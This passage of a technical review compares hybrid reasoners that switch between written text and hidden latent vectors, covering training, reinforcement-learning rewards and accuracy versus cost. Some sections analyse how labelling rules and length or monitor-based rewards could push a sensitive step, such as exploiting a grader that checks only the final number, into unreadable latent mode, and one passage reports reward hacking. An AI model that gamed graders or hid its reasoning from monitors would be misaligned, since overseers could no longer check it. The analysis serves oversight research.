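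VITAL's schedule converts one more step at each stage, from left to right, as Coconut's does. Zhou and colleagues used three stages, each with three passes through the training data. The left-to-right order is much like the one that Yang and colleagues rejected. It may do less harm here because, by the end, only about a fifth of the tokens remain in any step, which leaves the model little ordinary text to rely on.

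The gate learns at the same time as the rest of the model. Writing $\ell_t = 1$ for a token that the example keeps and $\ell_t = 0$ for a latent step, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \ell_t \log p_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}) \;+\; 0.1 \sum_t \mathrm{CE}(\ell_t,\, g_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the item at position $t$ and $g_t$ is the gate's output. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the gate's probability moves away from the label. The first sum is the usual supervised loss on the tokens that remain, and the second trains the gate to reproduce the labels. After this stage, the gate in effect imitates LLMLingua-2. Its task is harder because LLMLingua-2 scored each token using the full text, while the gate can use only what came before.

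HyRea's curriculum raises the number of replaced steps from zero to a fixed limit. According to Papernotes, each boundary token counts four times as much as an ordinary token in the loss, to help the model learn where to switch. Accuracy fell from above 80% to below 10% as the number of latent steps per replaced step rose from one to eight. SWITCH can be trained with longer spans, perhaps because its curriculum lengthens them gradually.

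HybridAgent's preparation works differently, since it doesn't compress the hidden text. Each hidden token gets its own latent step, and the token's embedding serves as the target for that step. SWITCH and VITAL give their latent steps no target of this kind. HybridAgent's first epoch is ordinary text training on the marked solutions, which teaches the model to produce the boundary tokens. The second epoch freezes the model and trains only the adapter, $\mathcal{R}$, to turn each hidden state $h$ into the embedding of the hidden token $y$:

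$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{link}} = 1 - \cos\big(\mathcal{R}(h),\, \mathrm{Emb}(y)\big) + 0.2\,\big\lVert \mathcal{R}(h) - \mathrm{Emb}(y) \big\rVert^2$$

So far, the model has always received the true embeddings as input. At inference, it receives the adapter's approximations instead, and a small error at one step carries over into the next. In text mode, sampling a token always returns the input to a vector the model was trained on, but latent mode has no such step.

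The third epoch addresses this with two passes over each solution. On the first pass, the model reads the true text, and the adapter predicts an embedding for every latent position. On the second, those predictions replace the true embeddings, and the model and adapter train together on the result. This only partly matches the conditions in use, though Zou and colleagues consider them the same. Each prediction on the first pass is based on the true text, whereas in use it is based on a chain of earlier predictions that may be dozens of steps long.

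The two-pass training still seems to help a great deal. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% after the first epoch, 73.8% after the second and 84.2% after the third, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training on the full text. Some of the last gain may come from extra training, because one of the first two epochs trained only the adapter, so the third was only the second to train the model itself. Zou and colleagues don't report a test that replaces the third epoch with one of ordinary training.

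### None of the labels measures sensitivity

Suppose a solution included the sentence "The grader checks only the final number, so any working will do," which an overseer would want to read. SWITCH's rule would hide the parts the base model found hard to predict, while HyRea's rule could hide the whole sentence if the model found it easy. VITAL's rule would keep about a fifth of the tokens, perhaps "grader" and "number". None of these rules depends on what the sentence reveals about the model's intentions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL may make a model's behaviour less transparent and recommend safety checks before any high-stakes use, but their labelling includes no such check.

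HybridAgent's labelling instructions come closest to a test of sensitivity. They require text for any step that is "important for auditing/debugging", which a judge could reasonably apply to the sentence about the grader. But their examples are the step that states the final answer and the step that makes the key decision in the solution. HybridAgent also tells the judge to prefer latent mode and not to mark too many steps as text.

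The later check on the visible text has a similar gap. It tests whether a reader can follow the agent's decisions, but a solution can be easy to follow even if it leaves out a plan to cheat. Even with perfect labels, the model would also learn little about writing sensitive steps down, because Zou and colleagues' source material consists of demonstrations of mathematics and web search, which probably contain very few such steps.

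## Training the switch with reinforcement learning

After supervised training, the switch imitates the rule used to mark the training examples. Reinforcement learning can move it away from that rule because it rewards the model according to the results of its own attempts. GRPO assumes that every step produces a token, so developers have to adapt it to latent steps. How they adapt it determines which of the model's choices can shift toward higher reward.

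### Why GRPO cannot score a latent step

GRPO can make several updates from one batch of attempts. After the first update, the model in training is no longer quite the model that made the attempts, so the algorithm compares the two at every token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the sampled token, $x$ is the question and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything earlier in the attempt. A token that had a probability of 0.40 when the model sampled it and has 0.44 now gets a ratio of 1.1. The algorithm multiplies the ratio by the attempt's advantage, $A$, and limits how much a large change can count:

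$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

SWITCH and VITAL both set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so a right answer stops raising a token's probability once the token is 20% more likely than when the model sampled it.

A latent step has no usable probability ratio. The model computes the step's vector without randomness, so the vector has probability 1 given what came before. After an update, the model computes a slightly different vector from the same text, so the recorded vector has probability 0. The algorithm can't use these probabilities to work out how to make a good vector more likely.

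### Scoring only the sampled tokens

Yang and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both handle this by leaving latent steps out of the likelihood. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given everything before it. Latent steps contribute a factor of 1, so they drop out:

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t \in \text{text}} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, \tau_{<t}) \times \prod_{t \in \text{latent}} 1 = \prod_{t \in \text{text}} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})$$

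In the baker problem, with invented probabilities, the model opens a latent span (0.6), runs four latent steps (1 each), closes the span (0.99), writes "48 − 30 =" (0.9, counted as one token) and writes "18" (0.95). The probability of the whole attempt is the product of these, about 0.51, and only the four sampled choices lower it. The algorithm doesn't score the latent steps, but they still matter because they are part of the context for later tokens, so the probability of "18" depends on them.

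The reward trains the switch through the opening token, which is sampled and has a ratio like any other token. If an attempt opens a span, training makes the opening token more likely in that context when the attempt is rewarded well and less likely when it is rewarded poorly.

The method works only if the algorithm scores the text using the same latent vectors the model produced while writing it. HybridAgent records every latent vector along with the tokens and tool results. During the update, it feeds the whole recorded sequence through the network in one pass and recomputes only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. One pass is enough because the vectors are already recorded, whereas the original attempt had to compute them one after another. Zou and colleagues also check that this replay gives the original probabilities when the parameters haven't changed.

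SWITCH also replays recorded inputs, but Yang and colleagues put more emphasis on how the model generates its attempts. Fast text-generation software skips the latent steps, so they run the full latent loop during training, exactly as in later use. This is slow and needs a lot of memory. Each of their eight processors handles one question at a time, with five attempts per question, and the software splits each attempt at the boundary tokens and processes one piece at a time.

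Replay has a weakness, which Yue and colleagues point out for their own system. Latent vectors depend on the model's parameters, so after an update the model would no longer produce the recorded vectors. The ratio doesn't measure this change, because it compares how two versions of the model continue from the same old vectors. Yue and colleagues conclude that each attempt should be used for only one update. SWITCH uses each attempt three times. HybridAgent uses each one once, but divides a batch of 512 attempts into eight parts and updates after each, so the later parts are slightly out of date. The mismatch is probably small in both systems, since both use a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

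### Which parameters the reward can change

Treating the recorded vectors as constants has another consequence. Suppose a latent vector $z$ comes before a sampled token $y_t$. Changing the parameters $\theta$ affects the token's probability in two ways:

$$\frac{d \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid z)}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{how the model uses } z} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{which } z \text{ the model produces}}$$

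Replay keeps the first term and sets the second to zero. The reward can therefore teach the model when to open a span and how to use the result, but it can't directly teach the model to produce better vectors. Zou and colleagues prove that their update gives credit to the complete recorded attempt. The proof is sound, but it holds the vectors fixed, so it doesn't show that the reward improves them.

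In HybridAgent, Zou and colleagues use the reward to train all the parameters of the language model but freeze the adapter, HybridLink, so that the step from hidden state to latent input stays the same throughout. The replay runs through the latent positions with gradients on, so the reward can also change how the model processes latent vectors. Freezing the adapter may also help an overseer. Supervised training trained it to produce vectors close to word embeddings, and the reward can't retrain it, although changes in the language model could still shift the hidden states it receives.

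In SWITCH, the reward directly trains less of the latent computation. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that gradients propagate through the recurrent latent steps, but their appendix and limitations section describe latent steps that run without gradients, so only the text positions contribute to the update. They conclude that the supervised stages mostly shaped the latent vectors. Training on text positions still changes these vectors indirectly, because the same weights process text and latent steps.

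In both systems, the reward has little effect on how long a latent span lasts. HybridAgent doesn't sample its exit from latent mode, so the exit has probability 1 and no probability ratio in the training objective. SWITCH samples its closing token, but almost every attempt leaves latent mode at the first opportunity, so the algorithm has few different span lengths to compare.

The method also depends on the model writing some of its reasoning. Özeren and Assenmacher, whose model wrote nothing before its answer, left latent steps out of GRPO in the same way and saw almost no gain. They then tried to train the latent steps directly, using their small network that predicts whether an answer will be right and rewarding vectors it scored highly. Training was unstable, and accuracy on MATH-500 ended at 8.4%, no better than before. Freezing the network made training smoother but did not raise accuracy.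 They attribute this partly to reward hacking, in which the model found vectors that scored well without reasoning any better.

### Making the gate's decision an action

VITAL has no opening token, so Zhou and colleagues treat the gate's decision as something the model samples. At each step, the gate gives a probability $g_t$ of text mode. The probability of the whole step then has two cases:

$$\pi_\theta(\text{step } t) = \begin{cases} g_t \cdot p_t(y_t) & \text{if the model writes the token } y_t \\ 1 - g_t & \text{if it takes a latent step} \end{cases}$$

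If the gate gives text a probability of 0.9 and the model then gives the token "48" a probability of 0.8, writing "48" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and taking a latent step has a probability of 0.1. The decision to use a vector has a probability even though the vector itself does not, so every step of an attempt has a ratio.

VITAL's gate chooses between text and latent mode at every step, which gives the reward many more decisions to act on than in SWITCH, where an answer may open a latent span only once or twice in well over a thousand tokens. The reward changes the gate's parameters and, through the hidden state the gate takes as input, the rest of the model. Clipping keeps each change gradual. If a latent step had a probability of 0.10, a good result stops raising it once it reaches 0.12.

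The formula requires the model to sample the gate's decision during training, but in use VITAL applies a fixed threshold of 0.5. At a position where the gate gives text a probability of 0.55, the model would take a latent step 45% of the time in training and never in use. If training lowered that probability to 0.45, the model in use would always take a latent step there. A small change in training can therefore switch the mode completely at one position, so anyone testing VITAL should apply the threshold it will have in use.

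### Sampling a word, or sampling the vector

HRPO avoids the problem because it samples a word at every step, so every step has an ordinary token probability. Yue and colleagues use a simple form of policy gradient, without ratios:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, H_{<t})\right]$$

$H_{<t}$ is the latent information mixed in so far, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. HRPO subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The gate's mixing weight isn't sampled, so it has no probability, but the reward still changes it through ordinary backpropagation because the weight affects the next input and therefore the probabilities of later words. This reward can't train the model to skip a word in favour of a vector, since HRPO has no such option, but it can favour shorter text or a larger latent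 contribution.

Another solution is to make the latent vectors themselves random. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LaDi-RL*, generate them with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over several steps. Each step adds a little fresh noise, so the next vector comes from a normal distribution with a known mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$:

$$\log p(z_{k+1} \mid z_k) = -\frac{\lVert z_{k+1} - \mu(z_k) \rVert^2}{2 s^2} + \text{constant}$$

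This gives every latent step a probability density, so GRPO can use its usual ratio. When an attempt succeeds, training moves the predicted mean towards the vector the model sampled. The reward therefore trains the content of the latent reasoning directly, which isn't possible in SWITCH or HybridAgent.

Randomness in both stages makes it harder to tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad set of vectors or from bad text based on good vectors. Kang and colleagues therefore write several texts from each set of vectors and score the set by their average reward. A set that leads to three right answers out of four scores higher than a set that leads to one. They then compare each text only with others from the same vectors. Their method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on text by 5.7 percentage points in mathematics and 9.4 in code generation, with one attempt per problem.

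LaDi-RL has no switch to train, because its latent block has a fixed size and always comes directly after the question. In principle, a developer could combine random latent vectors with a learned opening token. Yang and colleagues say that a natural next step for SWITCH is to let the model sample its latent steps.

### What each system rewards

The table lists the rewards. SWITCH adds up its reward terms, weighted so that correctness dominates. The table gives the values of these terms before weighting, except for the length bonus.

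| System | Correctness | Format | Use of latent mode | Length | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWITCH | 1 if right, −1 if wrong | 1 for well-formed boundary tokens, otherwise −1 | 1 for a right answer with at least one latent span | Optional: up to 0.1 for a short right answer that uses latent mode | None |
| HybridAgent | Mathematics: 1 or 0. Search: 0 to 1 for word overlap with the reference answer | −1 if invalid | None | None | 0.1 for using both Python and search |
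| VITAL, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 1 or 0 | None | None | Raises the reward for a right answer by up to half | None |
| VITAL, Qwen3-1.7B | 1 or 0 | None | None | None | None |
| HRPO | 1 or 0 | None | None | None | None |

SWITCH is the only system that directly gives the model a bonus for using latent mode. Yang and colleagues added the bonus to keep the model from falling back on plain text, and a single latent span earns all of it. Their optional length bonus also requires a latent span, and it counts only visible tokens. A correct answer gets the full 0.1 at 800 visible tokens or fewer and nothing at 2,000 or more. Between those limits, moving 120 tokens of reasoning into latent mode adds 0.01, however many latent steps replace them.

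Zou and colleagues reward neither mode, so that HybridAgent can learn its own balance between them. Their tool bonus rewards tool calls, which are written in text, but not the reasoning that leads to them. They tested the reward on an 8-billion-parameter model by removing one term at a time. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.2% without the correctness term, to 80.6% without the format term and to 84.2% without the tool term. The supervised model had scored 78.4%, so the format and tool terms alone added only 0.8 points. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, removing the tool term lowered accuracy more, by 4.9 points. The tests measured accuracy, not how each term affected the choice of mode.

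A reward without a length term can still favour short answers. An attempt that reaches the software's length limit usually ends without an answer and earns no correctness reward. In one SWITCH run without the length bonus, 18.4% of answers on MATH-500 reached the limit. VITAL also divides each attempt's advantage by its number of steps. With equal advantages, each decision in a correct 100-step answer is therefore reinforced three times as strongly as each decision in a correct 300-step answer. However, decisions in long wrong answers are also penalised less, which favours longer answers.

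### How the reward changes one decision

A single decision shows what these rewards select for. Suppose the model chooses latent mode with probability $p$ and text mode with probability $1-p$. Let $R_L$ be the average reward when it chooses latent mode here and then carries on as usual, and let $R_T$ be the average when it chooses text. The expected reward is

$$J = p\,R_L + (1-p)\,R_T$$

The model doesn't store $p$ directly. It computes a score $\ell$, the logit, and converts it to a probability with $p = \sigma(\ell)$, whose slope is $p(1-p)$. The change in expected reward as the logit rises is therefore

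$$\frac{dJ}{d\ell} = \frac{dp}{d\ell}\cdot\frac{dJ}{dp} = p(1-p)\,(R_L - R_T)$$

The same result holds for a boundary token that competes with the whole vocabulary, if $R_T$ is the average reward over all the other tokens. Training makes whichever mode earns more reward on average more likely, even if the difference is tiny. The formula doesn't account for whether a person could read the step, unless the developer includes that in the reward.

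The factor $p(1-p)$ determines the speed of learning. It is 0.25 when the model is undecided and close to zero when it is nearly certain. After supervised training, the factor for SWITCH's opening token is about 0.13 at the labelled positions, where the token's average probability was 0.85, and 0.003 at randomly chosen other positions, so learning is about forty times faster at the labelled ones. Because reinforcement learning can easily remove a span that the labels suggested but will rarely discover a useful one elsewhere, the labelling rule continues to influence the switch long after supervised training ends.

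Small groups slow learning further. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so if every attempt makes the same choice at a shared point in the text, their effects on that choice's probability cancel out. If the model makes one choice with a probability of 0.85, all five attempts in a SWITCH group would make the same choice 44% of the time. That would happen 27% of the time in HybridAgent's groups of eight and less than 1% of the time in VITAL's groups of 32.

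Standard GRPO also penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed reference copy of itself. VITAL drops this penalty, and HybridAgent sets its weight to zero. SWITCH measures the penalty against the version of the model that made the latest attempts, which saves memory, but this reference moves with the model. In all three systems, a small preference for one mode can build up over hundreds of updates, with nothing to pull the switch back to its supervised behaviour. Of the systems in the table, only HRPO keeps a fixed reference.

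### When the less accurate mode wins

Yang and colleagues describe SWITCH's bonus for latent mode in two ways, and the difference can reverse which mode the model learns to prefer. In the main text, the bonus is 1 for a right answer in latent mode and 0 otherwise. The appendix's formula also subtracts 1 for a wrong answer in latent mode. Suppose the bonus has a weight of 0.2 and both modes are equally accurate. On an easy question that the model gets right 80% of the time, using latent mode adds an average of 0.16 to the reward under the main text's version and 0.12 under the appendix's. On a hard question with 30% accuracy, it adds 0.06 under the first version and subtracts 0.08 under the second. The appendix's formula would therefore teach the model to write out its reasoning on hard questions, while the main text's version would favour latent mode on all questions.

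VITAL's length reward can favour latent mode even when it is less accurate. For an attempt with $T$ steps, counting both text and latent steps, Zhou and colleagues use

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta\left(1 - \dfrac{T}{T_{\max}}\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Take invented values of $\beta = 0.2$ and $T_{\max} = 500$. Choosing text leads to 80% accuracy and 300 steps, and choosing latent mode leads to 76% accuracy and 100 steps. The average rewards are

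$$R_T = 0.80 \times \left(1 + 0.2 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{300}{500}\right)\right) = 0.864$$

$$R_L = 0.76 \times \left(1 + 0.2 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{100}{500}\right)\right) = 0.882$$

Latent mode earns 0.018 more reward on average, so training makes it more likely, even though it gives four more wrong answers per hundred questions. With these lengths, it would earn more than text until its accuracy fell below 74.5%. Zhou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, which would lower that limit to 68.6%. If the reward depended only on correctness, text would earn 0.04 more than latent mode.

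GRPO can make the effect stronger on easy questions. If every attempt at a question is right, the model learns only from the length term. Suppose half the attempts take 300 steps and earn a reward of 1.08, while the other half take 100 steps and earn 1.16. The difference is small, but GRPO divides by the spread within the group, so the long attempts get an advantage of −1 and the short ones get +1. Those are the same advantages that wrong and right answers would get if half the group had failed.

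The length reward seems to have had a mild effect in VITAL's runs. With it, the GPT-2 model's average reasoning length fell from 9.6 to 9.4 steps, and accuracy rose slightly. Supervised training had already made the reasoning very short, so there was little left to cut. This average counts both text and hidden steps, so it may not reveal a shift from one mode to the other. Larger models that write hundreds or thousands of tokens have much more to gain from a length reward.

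The same calculation applies to a sensitive step, such as exploiting a grader that checks only the final number. The exploit earns the correctness reward whether the model works it out in text or in latent mode. HybridAgent's reward would therefore favour neither mode, while SWITCH's bonus and VITAL's length term would favour latent mode. A penalty for text that a monitor flags would lower $R_T$ but not $R_L$, which could also push the step into latent mode.

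## Comparing accuracy and cost with ordinary text reasoning

Reasoning in hidden vectors is harder to read than reasoning in text, so it should produce better answers or use less compute. To test this, researchers compare a hybrid reasoner with a text model built from the same base model. The comparison is fair only if both models train on the same questions and both or neither receive reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning also improves text reasoning. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised the MATH-500 scores of three text agents by 3.2 to 3.8 points.

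Researchers count cost in three ways. The simplest is to count visible tokens, but this leaves out the latent steps. Counting every pass through the network includes them, and gives a rough estimate of the computation per answer:

$$C \approx 2P\,(n_{\text{text}} + n_{\text{latent}})$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, and the 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Suppose a text model generates 500 tokens, while a hybrid reasoner generates 250 tokens and takes 200 latent steps. The hybrid reasoner halves the visible text but reduces computation by only 10%. A latent step takes nearly as much computation as a text token because it runs through all the same layers. It can skip scoring the vocabulary, which uses about 8% of the parameters in Qwen3-8B. HybridAgent saves little of that computation because its exit rule compares each latent vector with every token in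 the vocabulary.

The third measure is wall-clock time, which matters most to users but also depends on the software. Standard text-generation software is highly optimised and doesn't support latent steps, so a hybrid reasoner may be slow only because its code is less optimised.

The table gives results on MATH-500, which all of these teams used. Steps include both text tokens and latent steps. HybridAgent's step counts also cover 60 problems from AIME, a harder school mathematics competition.

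| System and model size | Text accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Steps per answer, text → hybrid | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWITCH, 8B | 80.6% | 79.3% | 2,079 → about 1,725 | Hybrid only |
| VITAL, 1.7B | 35.0% | 34.8% | 303 → 137 | Hybrid only |
| HybridAgent, 8B | 82.0% | 84.6% | 596 → 472 | Both |
| HybridAgent, 14B | 87.4% | 88.2% | 497 → 467 | Both |
| HRPO, 1.5B | 52.4% | 53.6% | No average given | Both |
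| HRPO, 3B | 60.4% | 63.0% | No average given | Both |
| SwiReasoning, 8B | 96.0% | 98.4% | Large budget for both | None added |

With 500 questions and accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin of error on a single score is about 3.5 points. None of the trained systems differs from its text baseline by that much.

### The two meanings of SWITCH's 79.3%

Yang and colleagues report 79.3% accuracy for SWITCH in their main comparison, which should cover all 500 problems. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 79.3% as its accuracy on only the 58% of problems where it opened a latent span. Both figures could describe the same run only if SWITCH also got 79.3% of the remaining problems right.

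In the appendix, Yang and colleagues describe a training run that they logged in detail and call representative. After 800 training steps, that model also switched on 58% of problems, but it scored 72.6% overall and 67.8% on the problems where it switched. They say the 79.3% in the main comparison comes from their strongest run, which explains why it is higher than 72.6% but not why the same number appears under two definitions.

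The score before reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because at least one entry in the main comparison is mislabelled. The comparison gives 66.7%, but the appendix shows that this is the accuracy on problems where the model switched, and that its overall accuracy was 70.0%.

A breakdown by difficulty supports the lower figure for the logged run. On MATH-500, SWITCH solved 93.0% of the 43 problems at level 1, 90.0% of the 90 at level 2, 83.8% of the 105 at level 3, 64.1% of the 128 at level 4 and 53.7% of the 134 at level 5. That makes 363 right answers out of 500, or 72.6%.

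The apparent benefit of reinforcement learning depends on which figure is used. Yang and colleagues credit it with a gain of 12.6 points on problems where the model switched (the difference between 79.3% and 66.7%). In the logged run, the gain on these problems was 7.9 points after 200 training steps and only 1.1 points after 800. Overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.0% by step 200, then fell to 75.0% at step 600 and 72.6% at step 800. Some of the final errors may come from answers cut off at the length limit.

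Text reasoning scored about one point above SWITCH's best run and eight points above its representative run. On GSM8K, SWITCH scored 89.2% and text reasoning scored 88.6%. That difference is about eight questions out of 1,319 and could easily be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also emphasise that SWITCH beats the best purely latent method they tested by 25.7 points on MATH-500. But SWITCH generated far more tokens, 1,721 per problem compared with about 12 for the other method.

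### When only the hybrid model gets reinforcement learning

After supervised training alone, the hybrid reasoner SWITCH scored 70.0% on MATH-500 against 80.6% for its text baseline, and VITAL, also a hybrid, averaged 41.6% over four tests against 49.4%. Reinforcement learning then narrowed or closed the gap, but the text baselines had only supervised training, and neither team reports how much reinforcement learning would have helped them. If SWITCH's text baseline had improved as much as Zou and colleagues' text agents did, it would have reached about 84%. This estimate is rough because the training data and the base model's preparation differed.

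Zhou and colleagues report that VITAL, after reinforcement learning on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaged 50.8% with 96 steps per answer, while text reasoning averaged 49.4% with 312. The higher average comes entirely from ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Test | Text accuracy | VITAL accuracy | Text steps | VITAL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with solutions in sentences | 69.5% | 62.5% | 82 | 38 |
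| MATH | 35.6% | 34.4% | 321 | 140 |
| MATH-500 | 35.0% | 34.8% | 303 | 137 |
| ARC-C | 57.6% | 71.6% | 542 | 70 |

On the three mathematics tests alone, VITAL averages 43.9% and ordinary text reasoning averages 46.7%. VITAL's saving in steps also shrinks, from 69% to 55%. Even this comparison includes much the same material twice, because the MATH-500 problems come from the MATH test set.

Neither model was trained on ARC-C. The text model wrote more per question on ARC-C than on competition mathematics, but it scored lower than VITAL, even when VITAL had not yet had reinforcement learning. The text model may have handled the unfamiliar format badly, in which case its low score is weak evidence about whether latent steps help with science.

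Text reasoning was also more accurate than VITAL in Zhou and colleagues' smaller tests on arithmetic word problems. It led by 2.8 points with GPT-2, 3.7 points with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.4 points with a 3-billion-parameter one, although the largest VITAL model was trained without reinforcement learning. VITAL used about a third as many steps in each case, even though the text models' reasoning was already short, averaging about 25 tokens and containing little more than equations. Each result comes from a single run.

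The text baselines are also weak compared with what the same models can do. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the released Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B scored 96.0% and 92.0% on MATH-500 in ordinary text when allowed to reason at length. The text baselines for SWITCH and VITAL scored 80.6% and 35.0% after fine-tuning that taught them to write much shorter solutions. Anyone who wants the best answers from Qwen3-1.7B would therefore compare VITAL's 34.8% with 92.0%, not 35.0%, although reaching 92.0% takes many more steps. VITAL's result is relevant mainly to people who can run only a hundred or so steps.

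### When both models get reinforcement learning

HybridAgent has the fairest text baselines of the systems that actually switch between text and hidden vectors. Zou and colleagues trained text agents from the same base models and on the same questions, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they used both GRPO and ARPO, a related method for agents that use tools.

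They averaged HybridAgent's results over five runs and report a 95% interval of ±3.8 points for the mathematics average. HybridAgent's leads over GRPO on MATH-500 are smaller than this, at 2.6 points with 8 billion parameters and 0.8 with 14 billion. The interval for MATH-500 alone is probably narrower, because the average includes two AIME sets of only 30 problems each. HybridAgent also beat both kinds of text agent on every mathematics and knowledge test they report, at all three model sizes, so it probably has a small real advantage, though the size is uncertain.

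The leads are larger on tasks that require tools. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were:

| Test | Text with GRPO | Text with ARPO | HybridAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, general assistant tasks | 32.0% | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| WebWalker, finding facts within websites | 30.0% | 32.0% | 42.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-written questions | 7.8% | 8.8% | 14.4% |
| DeepSearchQA, collecting complete lists of answers | 17.3% | 18.0% | 20.0% |

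The 95% interval for HybridAgent's agentic scores is 1.7 points, so variation between runs can't explain these gaps. But HybridAgent earned a reward bonus for using both search and Python, and Zou and colleagues don't say whether the text agents did too. Without the bonus, HybridAgent's GAIA score fell to 38.8%, the same as ARPO's, but its WebWalker score was still 41.0%, nine points above ARPO's. The bonus could therefore explain the GAIA lead over ARPO but not most of the WebWalker lead.

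HybridAgent also gained more from repeated attempts than the text agent. Zou and colleagues gave each agent up to 64 tries at 100 hard mathematics and science questions and counted a question as solved if any try was right. At 14 billion parameters, HybridAgent scored 76.7% and the text agent 66.7%. Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the right answer, such as running good tests on code.

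Yue and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train both their method, HRPO, and the text-only models they compared it with. On five science and mathematics tests, HRPO averaged 61.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 60.7% for text reasoning trained with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 70.0% and 69.1%. The gains were larger on factual questions that came with retrieved documents. On these, the smaller model scored 33.7% with HRPO, compared with 30.7% for text reasoning trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and 26.1% with GRPO. HRPO still writes a token at every step, so its gains come from richer inputs rather than from skipping written reasoning.

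### How much computation the latent steps save

On the MATH-500 and AIME problems, HybridAgent wrote 49% fewer text tokens than the matched text agent at 8 billion parameters and 43% fewer at 14 billion. Counting latent steps as well reduces the savings to 21% and 6%. The 14-billion-parameter model therefore replaced much of its text reasoning with latent steps but saved very little computation on these problems.

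Zou and colleagues' broader averages are more favourable. Total steps fell by 35% at 4 billion parameters, 52% at 8 billion and 54% at 14 billion. If those averages cover all their tasks, most of the saving must come from search and tool use, where text agents write much more. HybridAgent also answered 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast, roughly as expected from the reduction in steps.

The paper's estimates of computation are harder to reconcile with the step counts. By these estimates, HybridAgent needs 3.7 times less computation than a text agent at 4 billion parameters, 3.6 times less at 8 billion and 2.7 times less at 14 billion. But a 35% cut in steps at 4 billion parameters should reduce computation by a factor of only about 1.5.

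The problem seems to be in the text agent's figure, which Zou and colleagues give as 51.2 trillion operations per question. By the formula above, a 4-billion-parameter model would need about 6,400 steps to use that many operations, but their step count is about 1,900. The figures roughly agree at 14 billion parameters, where 66.9 trillion operations imply roughly 2,300 steps and the step count is 2,200. The two analyses may have averaged over different questions. Until that is clear, the measured speed is a better guide than the estimated operation count.

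SWITCH, by contrast, probably saves steps mostly by writing less, which a text model could also learn to do. It wrote 17% fewer visible tokens than the text baseline on MATH-500 and 12% fewer on GSM8K. But in the logged run, it averaged only about four latent steps per MATH-500 problem because many answers used none, and so few steps are unlikely to have replaced 358 tokens of text.

Yang and colleagues' optional length bonus shortened the answers further. Visible tokens fell from 1,919 to 1,276 and answers stopped reaching the length limit, but accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.0%. They didn't give a text model the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether latent mode makes short answers easier to learn.

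Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report wall-clock times. In VITAL, each latent step replaces a run of dropped tokens, so the number of steps should be a fair guide to speed if the software is efficient.

### Settings chosen on the test questions

Two of the smaller gains shrink further when HRPO is limited to a single setting for each group of tests. Yue and colleagues trained HRPO with three starting ranges for the gate, which determine how much latent information the model mixes in at first. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every score in the main comparison equals the best of the three settings on that test, and no single setting achieved them all. On the science and mathematics tests, the best single setting averaged 61.4%, which reduces the lead over GRPO from 1.0 points to 0.7. On the factual questions, the best single setting averaged 32.9%, which is still 2.2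 points above PPO.

SwiReasoning's reported lead also comes partly from choosing the best setting separately for each test. With Qwen3-1.7B, Shi and colleagues report an average of 62.9% over five tests, compared with 60.2% for ordinary sampling. They tried eleven values for the setting that controls how strongly the software mixes in the start-of-reasoning marker, and reported the best score for each test. The best single value averaged 61.9%, which reduces the lead from 2.7 points to 1.7.

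The size of the gain also depended on the minimum stay in text mode. Shi and colleagues chose 512 steps. With the four other lengths they tried, SwiReasoning still beat ordinary sampling by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so the finding that it helps is fairly secure. A developer who has to pick the settings before seeing the test should expect a smaller gain than the headline figure.

SwiReasoning was tested more broadly than any other system here. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the average over coding, factual and common-sense tests from 78.5% to 81.2%. Its largest gain was on a set of hard programming problems, from 43.2% to 61.4%. It is the only system here tested on models with more than 14 billion parameters. With Qwen3-32B, it averaged 84.3% on mathematics and science, against 82.4% for ordinary sampling and 83.2% for always taking the most probable word.

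### Retests and larger models

The scores for SWITCH, VITAL and HybridAgent all come from the teams that built them. HRPO has had one outside test, when Zhou and colleagues used it as a baseline for VITAL. On Qwen3-1.7B, it averaged 43.0% with 526 steps per answer, while supervised text reasoning averaged 49.4% with 312. HRPO's developers had found the opposite on both measures. The two results don't directly conflict, because the retest used a different model and a text baseline trained on worked solutions, which HRPO doesn't use. A competing team also has little reason to tune a baseline carefully. Still, the retest suggests that HRPO's small advantage may not carry over to other models.

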